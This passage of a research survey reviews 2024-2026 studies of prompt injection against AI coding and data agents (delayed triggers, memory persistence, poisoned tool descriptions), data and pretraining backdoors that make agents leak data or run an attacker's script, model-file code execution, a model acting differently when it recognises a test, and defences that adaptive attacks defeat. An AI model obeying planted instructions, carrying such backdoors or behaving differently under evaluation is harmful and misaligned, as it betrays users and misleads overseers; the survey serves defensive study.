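Most of these trials used mini-swe-agent, a simple research agent. The attacks succeeded less often on commercial products. In 150 trials of each product on the Python version of the application, the attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code, compared with 84.7% and 98.0% for the same models in mini-swe-agent.

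Neither product ever loosened file permissions or added the attacker's login key when the advice spelled out the operation, though both usually installed the attacker's package. After Fu and colleagues reworded the advice in more general terms, the first two actions succeeded in 33% to 47% of trials. At least some of the products' resistance depended on the advice's wording.

Warnings in the prompt were a poor defense. When the researchers told the agent that error messages might contain unsafe instructions, attacks still succeeded 94.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% on GPT-5.4-mini. A detailed list of restricted operations reduced these rates to 6.0% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of legitimate requests for similar operations.

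The experiment used a toy application, nobody had to approve commands, and the attacker already controlled a service that the victim depended on. Fu and colleagues do not expect the exact rates to carry over to production systems. The comparison between the three places is more likely to hold, since the trials were otherwise the same.

### Attacks that wait for a trigger

Planted text can also tell the agent to wait for a later event before acting. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) compared these delayed instructions with immediate ones in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. They wrote 896 pairs, each with a delayed and an immediate version that shared the same goal and document, and ran both versions on seven models in AgentDojo.

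Each test had two turns. In the first, the agent did a legitimate task and read the planted text. In the second, the user sent an ordinary message containing the trigger, such as a word of thanks. An attack counted as successful if the agent made the harmful tool call in either turn, so the plain version also had both turns to work.

| Model | Plain instruction | Delayed instruction |
|---|---|---|
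| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Five of the seven models almost never carried out a plain instruction, but three of those five carried out the delayed version in 13% to 34% of cases. In nearly all of these cases, the model acted in the second turn, after the trigger. Llama-3.1-8B, however, often acted as soon as it read the text, and it waited for the trigger in fewer than half of the successful attacks on it.

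Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that delayed attacks are especially dangerous for more capable, better-aligned models. The two Qwen models don't fit this conclusion well, because they ignored every plain instruction and nearly all the delayed ones. The table does show that a good score against plain instructions is a poor predictor of resistance to delayed ones.

Polite closing remarks were the most effective triggers. Grok-4.20 carried out 59.6% of the attacks that used one, compared with 19.3% of those triggered by a verb asking the agent to do something. Users are probably paying less attention by the time they thank an agent.

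The researchers also tested eight coding agents and Google Assistant. For the coding agents, they planted the text in a project's README, asked the agent to read the files, and then sent a message with the trigger. The attacker's aim was to send sensitive data to an outside server. They ran 30 plain attacks and 30 delayed ones on each product. At most one plain attack succeeded on any product, while between 13 and 25 delayed attacks did, including 13 on Codex and 15 on Claude Code.

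Thirty attempts give only a rough estimate. For a product with 13 successes, the 95% interval runs from 27% to 61%. Several products also used small or fast models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4-mini at a low reasoning setting in Codex, so the results may not hold for the larger models that many engineers choose.

If the injected instruction were delayed, the agent would run the attacker's command only after it had repaired the failing training job and the engineer had thanked it. The engineer might watch every command during the repair and see nothing wrong.

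### Instructions that outlast the task

Some agents save notes between sessions to remember a user's preferences. An attacker who uses a hostile document to get an instruction into those notes may not need the agent to read the document again. Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) tested this with Claude Code and OpenClaw in *When Malicious Instructions Persist*.

Researchers hid a request to remember a rule inside ordinary quiz material. The rule told the agent to leak information during a later task, for example by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. The 360 samples were split equally among plain text, PDF files and images. In a new session, they gave the agent a harmless task that matched the rule.

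Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of trials on average, and OpenClaw in 73.7%. In later sessions, the saved rule caused a leak 81.7% of the time on Claude Code and 55.5% on OpenClaw. If the second pair of rates covers only agents that had saved the rule, as its definition suggests, multiplying each agent's two rates gives an overall success rate of about 55% for Claude Code and 41% for OpenClaw. Meanwhile, the agents answered more than 80% of the quiz questions correctly, so a user would have had little reason to be suspicious.

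Huang and colleagues ran both agents on models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the Claude Code results are evidence about its memory system but not about Anthropic's own models. The experiment measured leaks rather than whether the agents carried out injected commands. But a coding agent that remembered a false setup rule could apply it to every later repair, even after the dataset's maintainers had cleaned up the README, so the engineer would have to clean the agent's memory as well.

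Injected instructions can also outlast a session when the agent has no memory feature. Fu and colleagues had an agent copy the attacker's instruction into a new test file while carrying it out. A fresh agent then ran that file, obeyed the instruction and created another file for the next agent. With each of three models, the attack passed through five agents in a row, the most that the researchers tried. The experiment shows that the attack can spread but doesn't measure how often it would.

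Tool descriptions persist in another way, because the software includes them in the prompt for as long as the tool is connected. However, the model may stop acting on an instruction in a description as a task gets longer. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, investigated this by disguising a malicious tool as a translator, with a description that told the agent to use it whenever corrupted text appeared.

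The researchers call an attack ε-persistent if the agent chooses the malicious tool with probability at least ε in every round where the condition holds. To measure ε, they placed the corrupted text at different rounds of a 20-round task, with 20 runs for each position. On most models tested, the attack's success rate fell close to zero in later rounds. When the researchers started the smallest Qwen model's reasoning with a few words about the corrupted text, it went from never choosing the tool to choosing it about 90% of the time. The text had still been in the prompt before this change, but the model had not been using it in its reasoning.

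Zhou and colleagues then used an optimisation program to find corrupted text that would prompt this reasoning by itself. They tested it at each of the 52 possible rounds in seven realistic tasks. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent chose the malicious tool in 39 rounds, compared with four for the simple version. On Llama-3.1-8B, the simple version already worked in 38 rounds, and optimisation raised this to 47. A poisoned description may therefore lose its effect during a long task, but that depends on the model, and an attacker can counteract it.

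### Repeated attempts

A low success rate is not much comfort if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attack has probability p of working on each attempt and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and 69 attempts are enough for even odds. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, an attacker needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. Text injected into a popular dataset's README could easily get that many, because each time an agent reads it counts as another attempt.

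Small experiments can easily miss rates this low. An attack with a 1% success rate would fail 30 times in a row about 74% of the time, so the absence of successes for plain instructions in commercial products doesn't show that those products are safe from them. The 896 cases on each model are much stronger evidence, because a 1% rate would almost certainly have produced at least one success. A 0.1% rate, however, would have produced none about 41% of the time.

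The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. If an attack always works on one company in 100 and never on the other 99, its average success rate is 1%. An attacker who tries all 100 companies is certain to succeed, while one who picks a company at random and tries it 100 times has only a 1% chance. When targets differ, the formula understates the chance of success across many targets and overstates it for repeated attempts on one.

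Hofer and colleagues' results on GPT-5 show this kind of clustering. They tested 80 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, using a language model to tune the attack text. They tried four separately tuned texts on each combination, six times each. The average success rate was 4.5% for text tuned to a single combination and 4.7% for text meant to work on many. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the attacks would have succeeded at least once in 24 runs on about two thirds of the combinations. They actually did so on about 14% with the first kind of text and 30% with the second. The average success rate therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 was vulnerable on some tasks and apparently safe on most.

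In practice, the chance of success also changes between attempts. An attacker who sees an attack fail can reword it, although one who planted text in a public file may never learn whether it worked. A defender who notices one attempt can remove the text before the next.

### Why published rates differ so widely

The clearest comparison between the two studies is Codex, which carried out none of the 30 plain instructions that Szczepaniak and colleagues put in a README but completed 61.3% of Fu and colleagues' attacks. Both studies used GPT-5.4-mini, so the model's age can't explain the gap. The attacker's goal doesn't explain it either. The README attacks had a goal close to sending a fake login key to an outside server, which Codex did in 93.3% of Fu and colleagues' trials of that action. The studies used different reasoning settings, and they put the injected text in different places, a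 README in one and an error message in the other. The text's location is probably the main reason for the gap, because it mattered so much when Fu and colleagues held everything else constant.

Newer models resisted injected instructions better in some other comparisons, but not all. GPT-4 obeyed nearly a quarter of InjecAgent's plain instructions, while GPT-4.1 obeyed none of the 896 in the later study, although the tests were different. In CIBER, GPT-4o had a higher overall attack success rate (69.3%) than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (63.2%) in the same agent. None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, so their rates may not apply to it.

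A low rate may also reflect a weak attacker. Hofer and colleagues had models write a single text meant to work against GPT-5 on many tasks. The text succeeded 0.4% of the time when the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote it and 4.7% when GPT-5 wrote it. Text tuned on small open models succeeded against GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. A benchmark that reuses old attack texts can therefore make a new model look safer than it is. Weak attacks can also make a defence look more effective than it is, so researchers now tune attacks against the defence they are testing.

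The reported rates also depend on how each study defines success. Szczepaniak and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent made the specific tool call the attacker wanted. If they had counted any change to the environment, the rate for delayed attacks on Llama-3.1-70B would have been 32.3% instead of 26.1%, partly because harmless actions also change the environment. InjecAgent's main figures exclude replies that didn't follow the required format, which raises the rate for models that often produced such replies.

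Newer models may also recognise that they are in a test. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions, during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, the company found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. These audits were not injection tests, but the same uncertainty could apply to injection tests. An agent that notices that a credential in a toy project is fake might be more careful than it would be with a real one.

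## Experiments on tampering with training data, models and evaluations

In most of those experiments the attacker wanted to steal data or install software. Tampering with a model or its training is harder to undo than a theft. A company that discovers that a key was stolen can replace it. After training a model on altered data, the company must notice that something is wrong, find the cause and train the model again.

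*Data poisoning* means altering training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wishes. The attacker often wants a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because their inputs don't contain the trigger.

### Data and labels

The model in the failing training job sorts customer messages. An attacker who could write to its training data might add a few hundred messages that contain a certain phrase and label them all as low priority. The model would probably learn to put any message with that phrase at the bottom of the queue. It would sort other messages as before, so its accuracy on a normal test set would hardly change.

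An attack that deletes data doesn't need a trigger. If the attacker's command removes every complaint about one type of fraud before the pipeline splits the data into training and test sets, the test set won't contain any of these complaints either, and the model might still score 95%. If they make up 3% of real messages and the model gets them all wrong, its true accuracy is 0.97 × 95%, or about 92%.

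Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, warn that hostile text in a dataset's README could make a research agent silently leave out inconvenient rows. They think readers of the resulting paper would not notice unless someone inspected a detailed log of the agent's work. Their article is a perspective piece and does not test this hypothesis, but it is plausible because some agents do obey planted text and dropping bad rows is a normal part of cleaning data. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) describes a similar danger for agents that analyse databases, which can treat stored text as instructions.

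### Training code and evaluations

An attacker who can edit the training script can tamper with training without changing the stored data. One added line could change labels as the script loads them, and anyone who compared the dataset with an approved copy would find no difference. The attacker could also change a setting so that the job trains on a different file or stops too early. A weaker model might not arouse suspicion, since results vary between training runs. If a coding agent has just made dozens of legitimate edits to the same script, a reviewer could easily overlook a malicious one.

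Evaluation code is valuable to an attacker because teams use its results to decide which model to deploy. A changed script could skip the cases that a model fails or report a fixed score.

The damage could spread further when an agent also relies on the score. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an agent developed medical models by changing the training code, running full training and validation, and keeping the change only if the main validation score improved. It could repeat this cycle up to 30 times. Nobody attacked the agent in that study, but an attacker who altered the score in such a loop would influence every later decision. The agent would keep whichever changes raised the false score, and its records would show steady progress.

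An attacker might also get poisoned data accepted without changing the evaluation code. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) considers an attacker who releases training data that plants a backdoor in a model and raises its score on a benchmark. A developer who chooses data by benchmark score has a good reason to use this data.

### Registry and serving settings

If an attacker replaces a model in the registry after a team has tested it, the test results don't apply to the model users receive. An attacker could also leave every model file alone and change the serving settings, for example to bring back an old version with a known weakness or to raise the score at which a spam filter blocks a message. Repeating the tests on the approved model would not reveal either change.

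A digital signature added at the end of training would expose a replaced file, but not a model that the company's own pipeline had trained on poisoned data, because that model would have a valid signature.

### Model files that run code

A saved model consists mostly of *weights*, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Many models are saved as pickle files, which can run code when opened, even though storing numbers doesn't require code. The pickle format can save almost any Python object as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. An instruction can make the loading program call a function, which might rebuild a table of weights or, in a malicious file, run a command.

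An attacker who put such a file in a registry could therefore run code on every machine that loaded it, including the servers that answer users. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, reduced this danger in version 2.6. It now calls only functions on a permitted list when it loads a file, unless the user turns this restriction off.

Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, avoids the problem by having no instructions to call functions. The file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights, and the rest is the numbers themselves. A loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The program could still have a bug, but the format gives a file's author no way to request code execution.

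Some models distributed in the safetensors format come with separate Python code that defines an unusual architecture, and running that code is as risky as running any stranger's program. The format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, because backdoored weights are ordinary numbers, just like those of a clean model.

### Poisoning the training of an agent

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on the training of agents. Developers often start with a *base model* published by someone else and *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of examples. For an agent, the examples come from *traces*, records of what an agent saw and did at each step. To save money, a developer may train a cheaper "student" agent on traces produced by a powerful "teacher" agent.

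The researchers considered three attackers: one who supplies poisoned traces, one who publishes a base model with a backdoor, and one who tampers with the websites or tools the teacher uses. Each attacker wanted the finished agent to send a user's private information to an outside server whenever it met the trigger. The tests used τ-Bench, where agents handle customer service requests with tools, and WebArena, where they carry out tasks on copies of websites.

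| Attack | Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned traces | τ-Bench | 100 (2.5%) | 97.1% |
| Poisoned traces | WebArena | 454 (1%) | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | τ-Bench | 50% in the base model | Above 90% |
| Backdoored base model, then clean fine-tuning | WebArena | 25% in the base model | 100% |
| Poisoned environment | τ-Bench | 200 (5%) | 100% |
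| Poisoned environment | WebArena | 1,242 (2.3%) | 91.7% |

With poisoned traces on τ-Bench, the backdoor appeared suddenly. No attacks succeeded after training with 40 poisoned samples, and about 1% succeeded with 80, but nearly all succeeded with 100. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number of samples that had any effect.

Boisvert and colleagues report that poisoned agents performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, though their detailed results are less clear-cut. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters completed 41.7% of τ-Bench's retail tasks after clean fine-tuning and 35.4% when 5% of the data was poisoned. That gap could be due to chance. Even if it isn't, a developer with no clean version for comparison would see a large improvement, because the model had completed only 22.6% before fine-tuning. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained to reason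 step by step. With 2% of the training data poisoned, attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time while benchmark scores held up.

Fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the backdoor from the base models, even with 5,000 clean samples on τ-Bench. But the researchers had poisoned these models very heavily, so the result may not apply to lightly poisoned ones. They also took the 7-billion-parameter model trained with 5% poisoned data and trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion. Its task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%. The agent could leak the data and still finish the task, so the reward did not discourage the leak.

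### From an injected page to a changed model

The poisoned-environment attack by Boisvert and colleagues is the closest published link between prompt injection and a changed model. They put injected text in a tool's output or in a hidden part of a web page. A teacher model obeyed the text, and the record of its actions became training data for a student model, so the attacker didn't need access to the dataset. On WebArena, other models first checked the traces for quality, but enough poisoned traces passed for the attack to work.

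The trigger in these tests was the injected text itself, so the student learned to obey a particular injection. Before fine-tuning, it already obeyed that text 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Fine-tuning made it much more vulnerable, but the attacker would still have to get the same text into the fine-tuned agent's input.

The company in the failing training job could have this problem if it saved its coding agent's sessions and trained a smaller agent on the successful ones. A session in which the agent obeyed the README and also repaired the job would count as a success, so the smaller agent might learn to run the attacker's command as part of a repair. This scenario extends Boisvert and colleagues' result, since they tested calls that leaked data and did not test shell commands.

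As a defence, four *guard models*, which are trained to recognise unsafe content, checked the data for poisoned samples before fine-tuning. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned data. The one that caught the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean τ-Bench samples, because customer service records contain many addresses and card details.

One guard model, AprielGuard, did much better on the poisoned web environment, where the data contained an obvious injection. It caught 69.3% of the 1,242 poisoned samples with no false alarms, which would leave about 380, or 0.7% of the dataset. The researchers argue that the remaining samples would still be enough for the attack to work, since in the direct attack, poisoning 0.5% of the data had some effect and poisoning 1% succeeded almost every time. That is plausible, but it relies on a comparison between attacks with different triggers, not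 on a model trained with the filtered data.

Guard models that monitored the finished agents also failed to stop the attacks. Another defence, Watch the Weights, looks for unusual activity linked to the changes that fine-tuning made. It flagged every attack on the backdoored base models, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena, which is too many false alarms for a developer to use it.

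### How few documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that poison a language model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. They found that the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data, as they report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Earlier studies had assumed that attackers would need to control a fixed share of this enormous body of text, such as 0.1%. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

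The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more data, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers measured the effect using *perplexity*, which is higher when text is less predictable. They considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

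The poisoned documents had an average length of 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens:

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

That is one token in about 620,000. If every document in the training set had the same average length, there would be about 155 million documents. A person who read 10,000 of them at random would have this chance of seeing at least one poisoned document:

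1 − (1 − 250/155,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1.6%

They would have to read about 430,000 documents for an even chance.

A company's own dataset is usually much smaller, which makes an edit easier to find. If the customer message dataset had 100,000 rows and an attacker altered 250, that would be 0.25% of the data. Someone who read 1,000 random rows would have a 92% chance of seeing an altered one, though they might not recognise it. Souly and colleagues did not test models that sort messages, so the figure of 250 is only illustrative here.

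They did test fine-tuning, with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the Llama tests, the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

Gibberish is simple to teach a model, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that Souly and colleagues' result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive *post-training*, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. A related backdoor, which switched the model's language, gradually weakened when they continued training on clean data.

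### A pretraining backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, then used clean post-training data to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the agent produce a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change the script later without changing the model.

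One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in that company's normal work. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the command.

| Parameters | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
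|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% figure counts a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, so the average rate per attempt could be as low as 8%. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and they scored close to clean models on ordinary tests.

These results came from documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Hu and colleagues also tried example conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. With the file path trigger, the conversations had a success rate of only 3.2% in the largest model. The prose documents were more effective, and they are also harder to filter out because they look like normal technical writing.

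This attack required far more text than the gibberish backdoor. The researchers cut the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 2,500 short documents. These contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues had used. At that share, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, again with 32 attempts each. This result comes from a single training run, so it is uncertain, but it suggests that a small number of documents may not be enough for a reliable attack of this kind.

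It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that attacks worked better as models grew. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, with about 40% remaining in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in one with 1.3 billion. That study tried to make models favour one named thing over another, with no hidden command, and most of its models were smaller than those Hu and colleagues tested. Both results may be right for their own kind of attack, but neither study included a model close to the size of today's leading ones.

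### Poisoned memories in a data science agent

An attacker can change how an agent works without changing its weights. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked DataInterpreter, a data science agent that looks up records of similar past tasks before starting a new one. They gave the agent a document containing code. When the agent ran it, the code created a store of 110 false memories. Ten of these recommended bad practices, such as marking a data check as passed without doing it.

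The researchers then gave the agent 12 ordinary requests. It made 48 retrievals in total, counting repeats, and 23 of them (47.9%) were of the ten bad records. The experiment did not measure how often the agent followed the advice in those records, and it involved no model training. The attacker's code had also written the harmless records, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would retrieve the bad ones if the rest of its memory came from real work.

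Some agents also rewrite their own procedures as they gain experience. *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning* (2026) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in these procedures, and *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) reports that attackers can exploit an agent's experience in this way. In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026), one successful injection led a defence that updates itself from experience to adopt a rule so broad that it blocked legitimate requests.

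### The missing end-to-end experiment

Searches of research preprints found no experiment in which injected text hijacked a data science or model-training agent and the agent then altered a model. The teacher in *Malice in Agentland* obeyed injected text but did not tamper with a training pipeline. The student acquired the teacher's bad behaviour because the developers had chosen to train it on the teacher's traces.

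*AutoBackdoor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the second half of the chain. Its agent invented a trigger, wrote poisoned examples, discarded the unconvincing ones and started the fine-tuning itself. With 200 poisoned examples, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time. But the agent belonged to the attacker and was following instructions, so the experiment shows that an agent can do the technical work, not that injected text could make someone else's agent do it.

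The chance that the whole attack succeeds is a product of three probabilities:

P(altered model) = P(agent obeys) × P(change reaches training, if the agent obeys) × P(model learns it, if the change reaches training)

Researchers have measured the first in toy projects and the last with data they poisoned themselves, but the middle one is still unknown. An injected edit might crash the job, or an engineer might spot it while reviewing the repair. But the attacker's command could download a finished set of poisoned examples, so the agent would not need to design them.

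A research team could measure the missing probability with a setup like the failing training job. They would plant a harmless backdoor instruction in the README, let the agent repair the job under normal review, run the nightly training, and test the uploaded model for the trigger. They would also need to repeat the experiment with a clean README to check that any change in the model came from the injection and not from an ordinary mistake by the agent.

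## Tests of trained resistance and injection detectors

A defender can try to lower the first probability in that chain, the chance that the agent obeys planted text, by training the model to resist instructions from untrusted sources. A defender can also add a *detector*, a separate classifier that looks for injected text or suspicious actions. Neither defence removes any of the agent's tools, so an attack that gets past them can do as much damage as before.

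### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) compared the language models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. It proposed training models to prioritize instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, then the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and finally the output of tools.

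A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be useless, so the researchers trained it to follow those consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a bot that a developer set up to sell cars should agree to speak Spanish but not to become a gardening helper. To create examples of acceptable instructions, the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request.

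For unacceptable instructions, the researchers mostly trained the model to answer as if it had never seen them. To make examples of indirect injection, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the first. They then trained the first model to give its original answer despite the planted text. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted some kinds of attack that were not in its training data, but it also refused or ignored some harmless requests.

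Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction in a tool's output as unacceptable. This rule is reasonable for a web search, but in the failing training job it would also stop the agent from following genuine setup advice in the README.

The ranking also depends on ordinary software labelling each piece of text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to anything inside a privileged tag, so a wrong label helps the attacker. There was a similar mistake in Cline's automated job, which copied the titles of issues filed by strangers into its agent's prompt.

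OpenAI continued this work in *IH-Challenge* (2026), where Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning and generated new attacks during training. Its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, so the failure rate fell by almost two thirds. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ranks instructions at five levels and accounts for the severity of each violation during training.

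### How SecAlign builds a training example

*StruQ* (2024) introduced a simpler division between a trusted prompt and untrusted data. A program puts them in separate fields, and the model is trained to follow instructions only in the prompt field. This resembles a parameterised database query, except that training doesn't guarantee the model will respect the separation.

*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on pairs of answers, one good and one bad. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example in which the user asks for a recipe for a dish. The data field names the dish, an omelette, but also contains a planted question about the origins of yoga. The good answer is an omelette recipe and the bad answer is about yoga. Training minimises this quantity, called the loss:

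L = −log σ( β [ log( π(g) / π₀(g) ) − log( π(b) / π₀(b) ) ] )

In this formula, g is the good answer and b is the bad one. π is the probability the model now gives an answer after reading the whole input, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes.

At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the loss with β set to 1 falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Training therefore favors the recipe over the yoga answer without requiring anyone to write a rule for what an injection looks like.

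Poorly chosen training examples can make a model ignore its user as well as injected instructions. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before SecAlign training and 6.2% afterwards. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and Sizhe Chen and colleagues found that this taught the model to ignore whatever instruction came last. When an agent starts work, the last instruction is usually the user's request, and the model sometimes gave no response to it.

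Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning instead. It also uses answers that the model itself wrote before training, because SecAlign's answers came from an older model and taught a different style. With both changes, the Llama model completed 84.5% of the ordinary tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% before training. The researchers could not fully explain why the trained model completed more tasks than the original.

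Another test suggests that the model had become better at treating text as data. When the researchers asked it to reword commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% before training.

However, the trained model was much weaker against an attack that used the model's internal calculations to find effective wording. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of ordinary text tasks, this attack succeeded 47.1% of the time against the trained model, compared with 98.1% against the original. Sizhe Chen and colleagues conclude that prompt injection "is not solved" and recommend combining their training with other defences.

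### Why detectors raise so many false alarms

A detector may screen text before the agent reads it, or check each action before the software carries it out. Many text detectors are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. They can miss an attack or raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless.

Suppose a company's agents read 100,000 files, web pages and error messages in a month, and ten of them contain planted instructions. The detector catches 90% of the planted instructions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless text. It would catch nine attacks, miss one and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real would be:

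(0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.9%

An engineer who had to read more than 100 alarms to find one attack would probably stop reading them carefully. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless text, about 8% of alarms would be real. The usual way to reduce false alarms is to make the detector less sensitive, which also makes it miss more attacks.

The company could block flagged text automatically, but the agent would then lose some material it needs. If an agent reads 50 harmless pieces of text during a repair and each has an independent 1% chance of being blocked, the chance that it loses at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%.

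Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used AgentDojo to measure how much detectors reduce an agent's ability to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of these tasks without a detector but only 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector.

Checking an agent's actions instead of the text it reads avoids some of these problems, because there are fewer actions to check. But a checker that tests whether an action fits the user's request might well approve the attacker's command in the failing training job, because the command looks like part of the repair.

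### Attacks tuned to the defence

Developers have often tested defences against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack, so a fair test must use an *adaptive attack*, which researchers design or tune against that specific defence.

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences, including detectors, warnings in the prompt and extra training, on 100 cases from InjecAgent. An undefended agent built on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, obeyed the original attacks in 56% of cases, and the best defence reduced this to 12%. An undefended agent built on Llama 3 8B obeyed them in only 9%. Once the researchers had tuned the attacks, more than half succeeded against every defence on both agents.

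One of the detectors flagged 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the tuned attacks on the Vicuna agent and 10% of those on the Llama agent. Another defence rejected text that was unusually hard to predict. On the Vicuna agent, an attack optimised without regard to this filter succeeded 24% of the time, while one tuned to the filter succeeded 76%.

The models were small, and the researchers gave the attacker full access to the model and the defence. They tested each defence alone and did not measure how it affected the model's ordinary work. A company that protects a private model with several defences would be harder to attack, though the study can't show by how much.

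Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. Many of the tests used larger models. Ten of the defences dealt mainly with prompt injection and two with jailbreaking. Previously reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For Meta-SecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.

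In the AgentDojo tests, a program wrote an attack, observed the agent's response and tried to improve the attack, making up to 800 attempts per case. The table gives results for two models, but the fixed-attack column covers only Gemini because that attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
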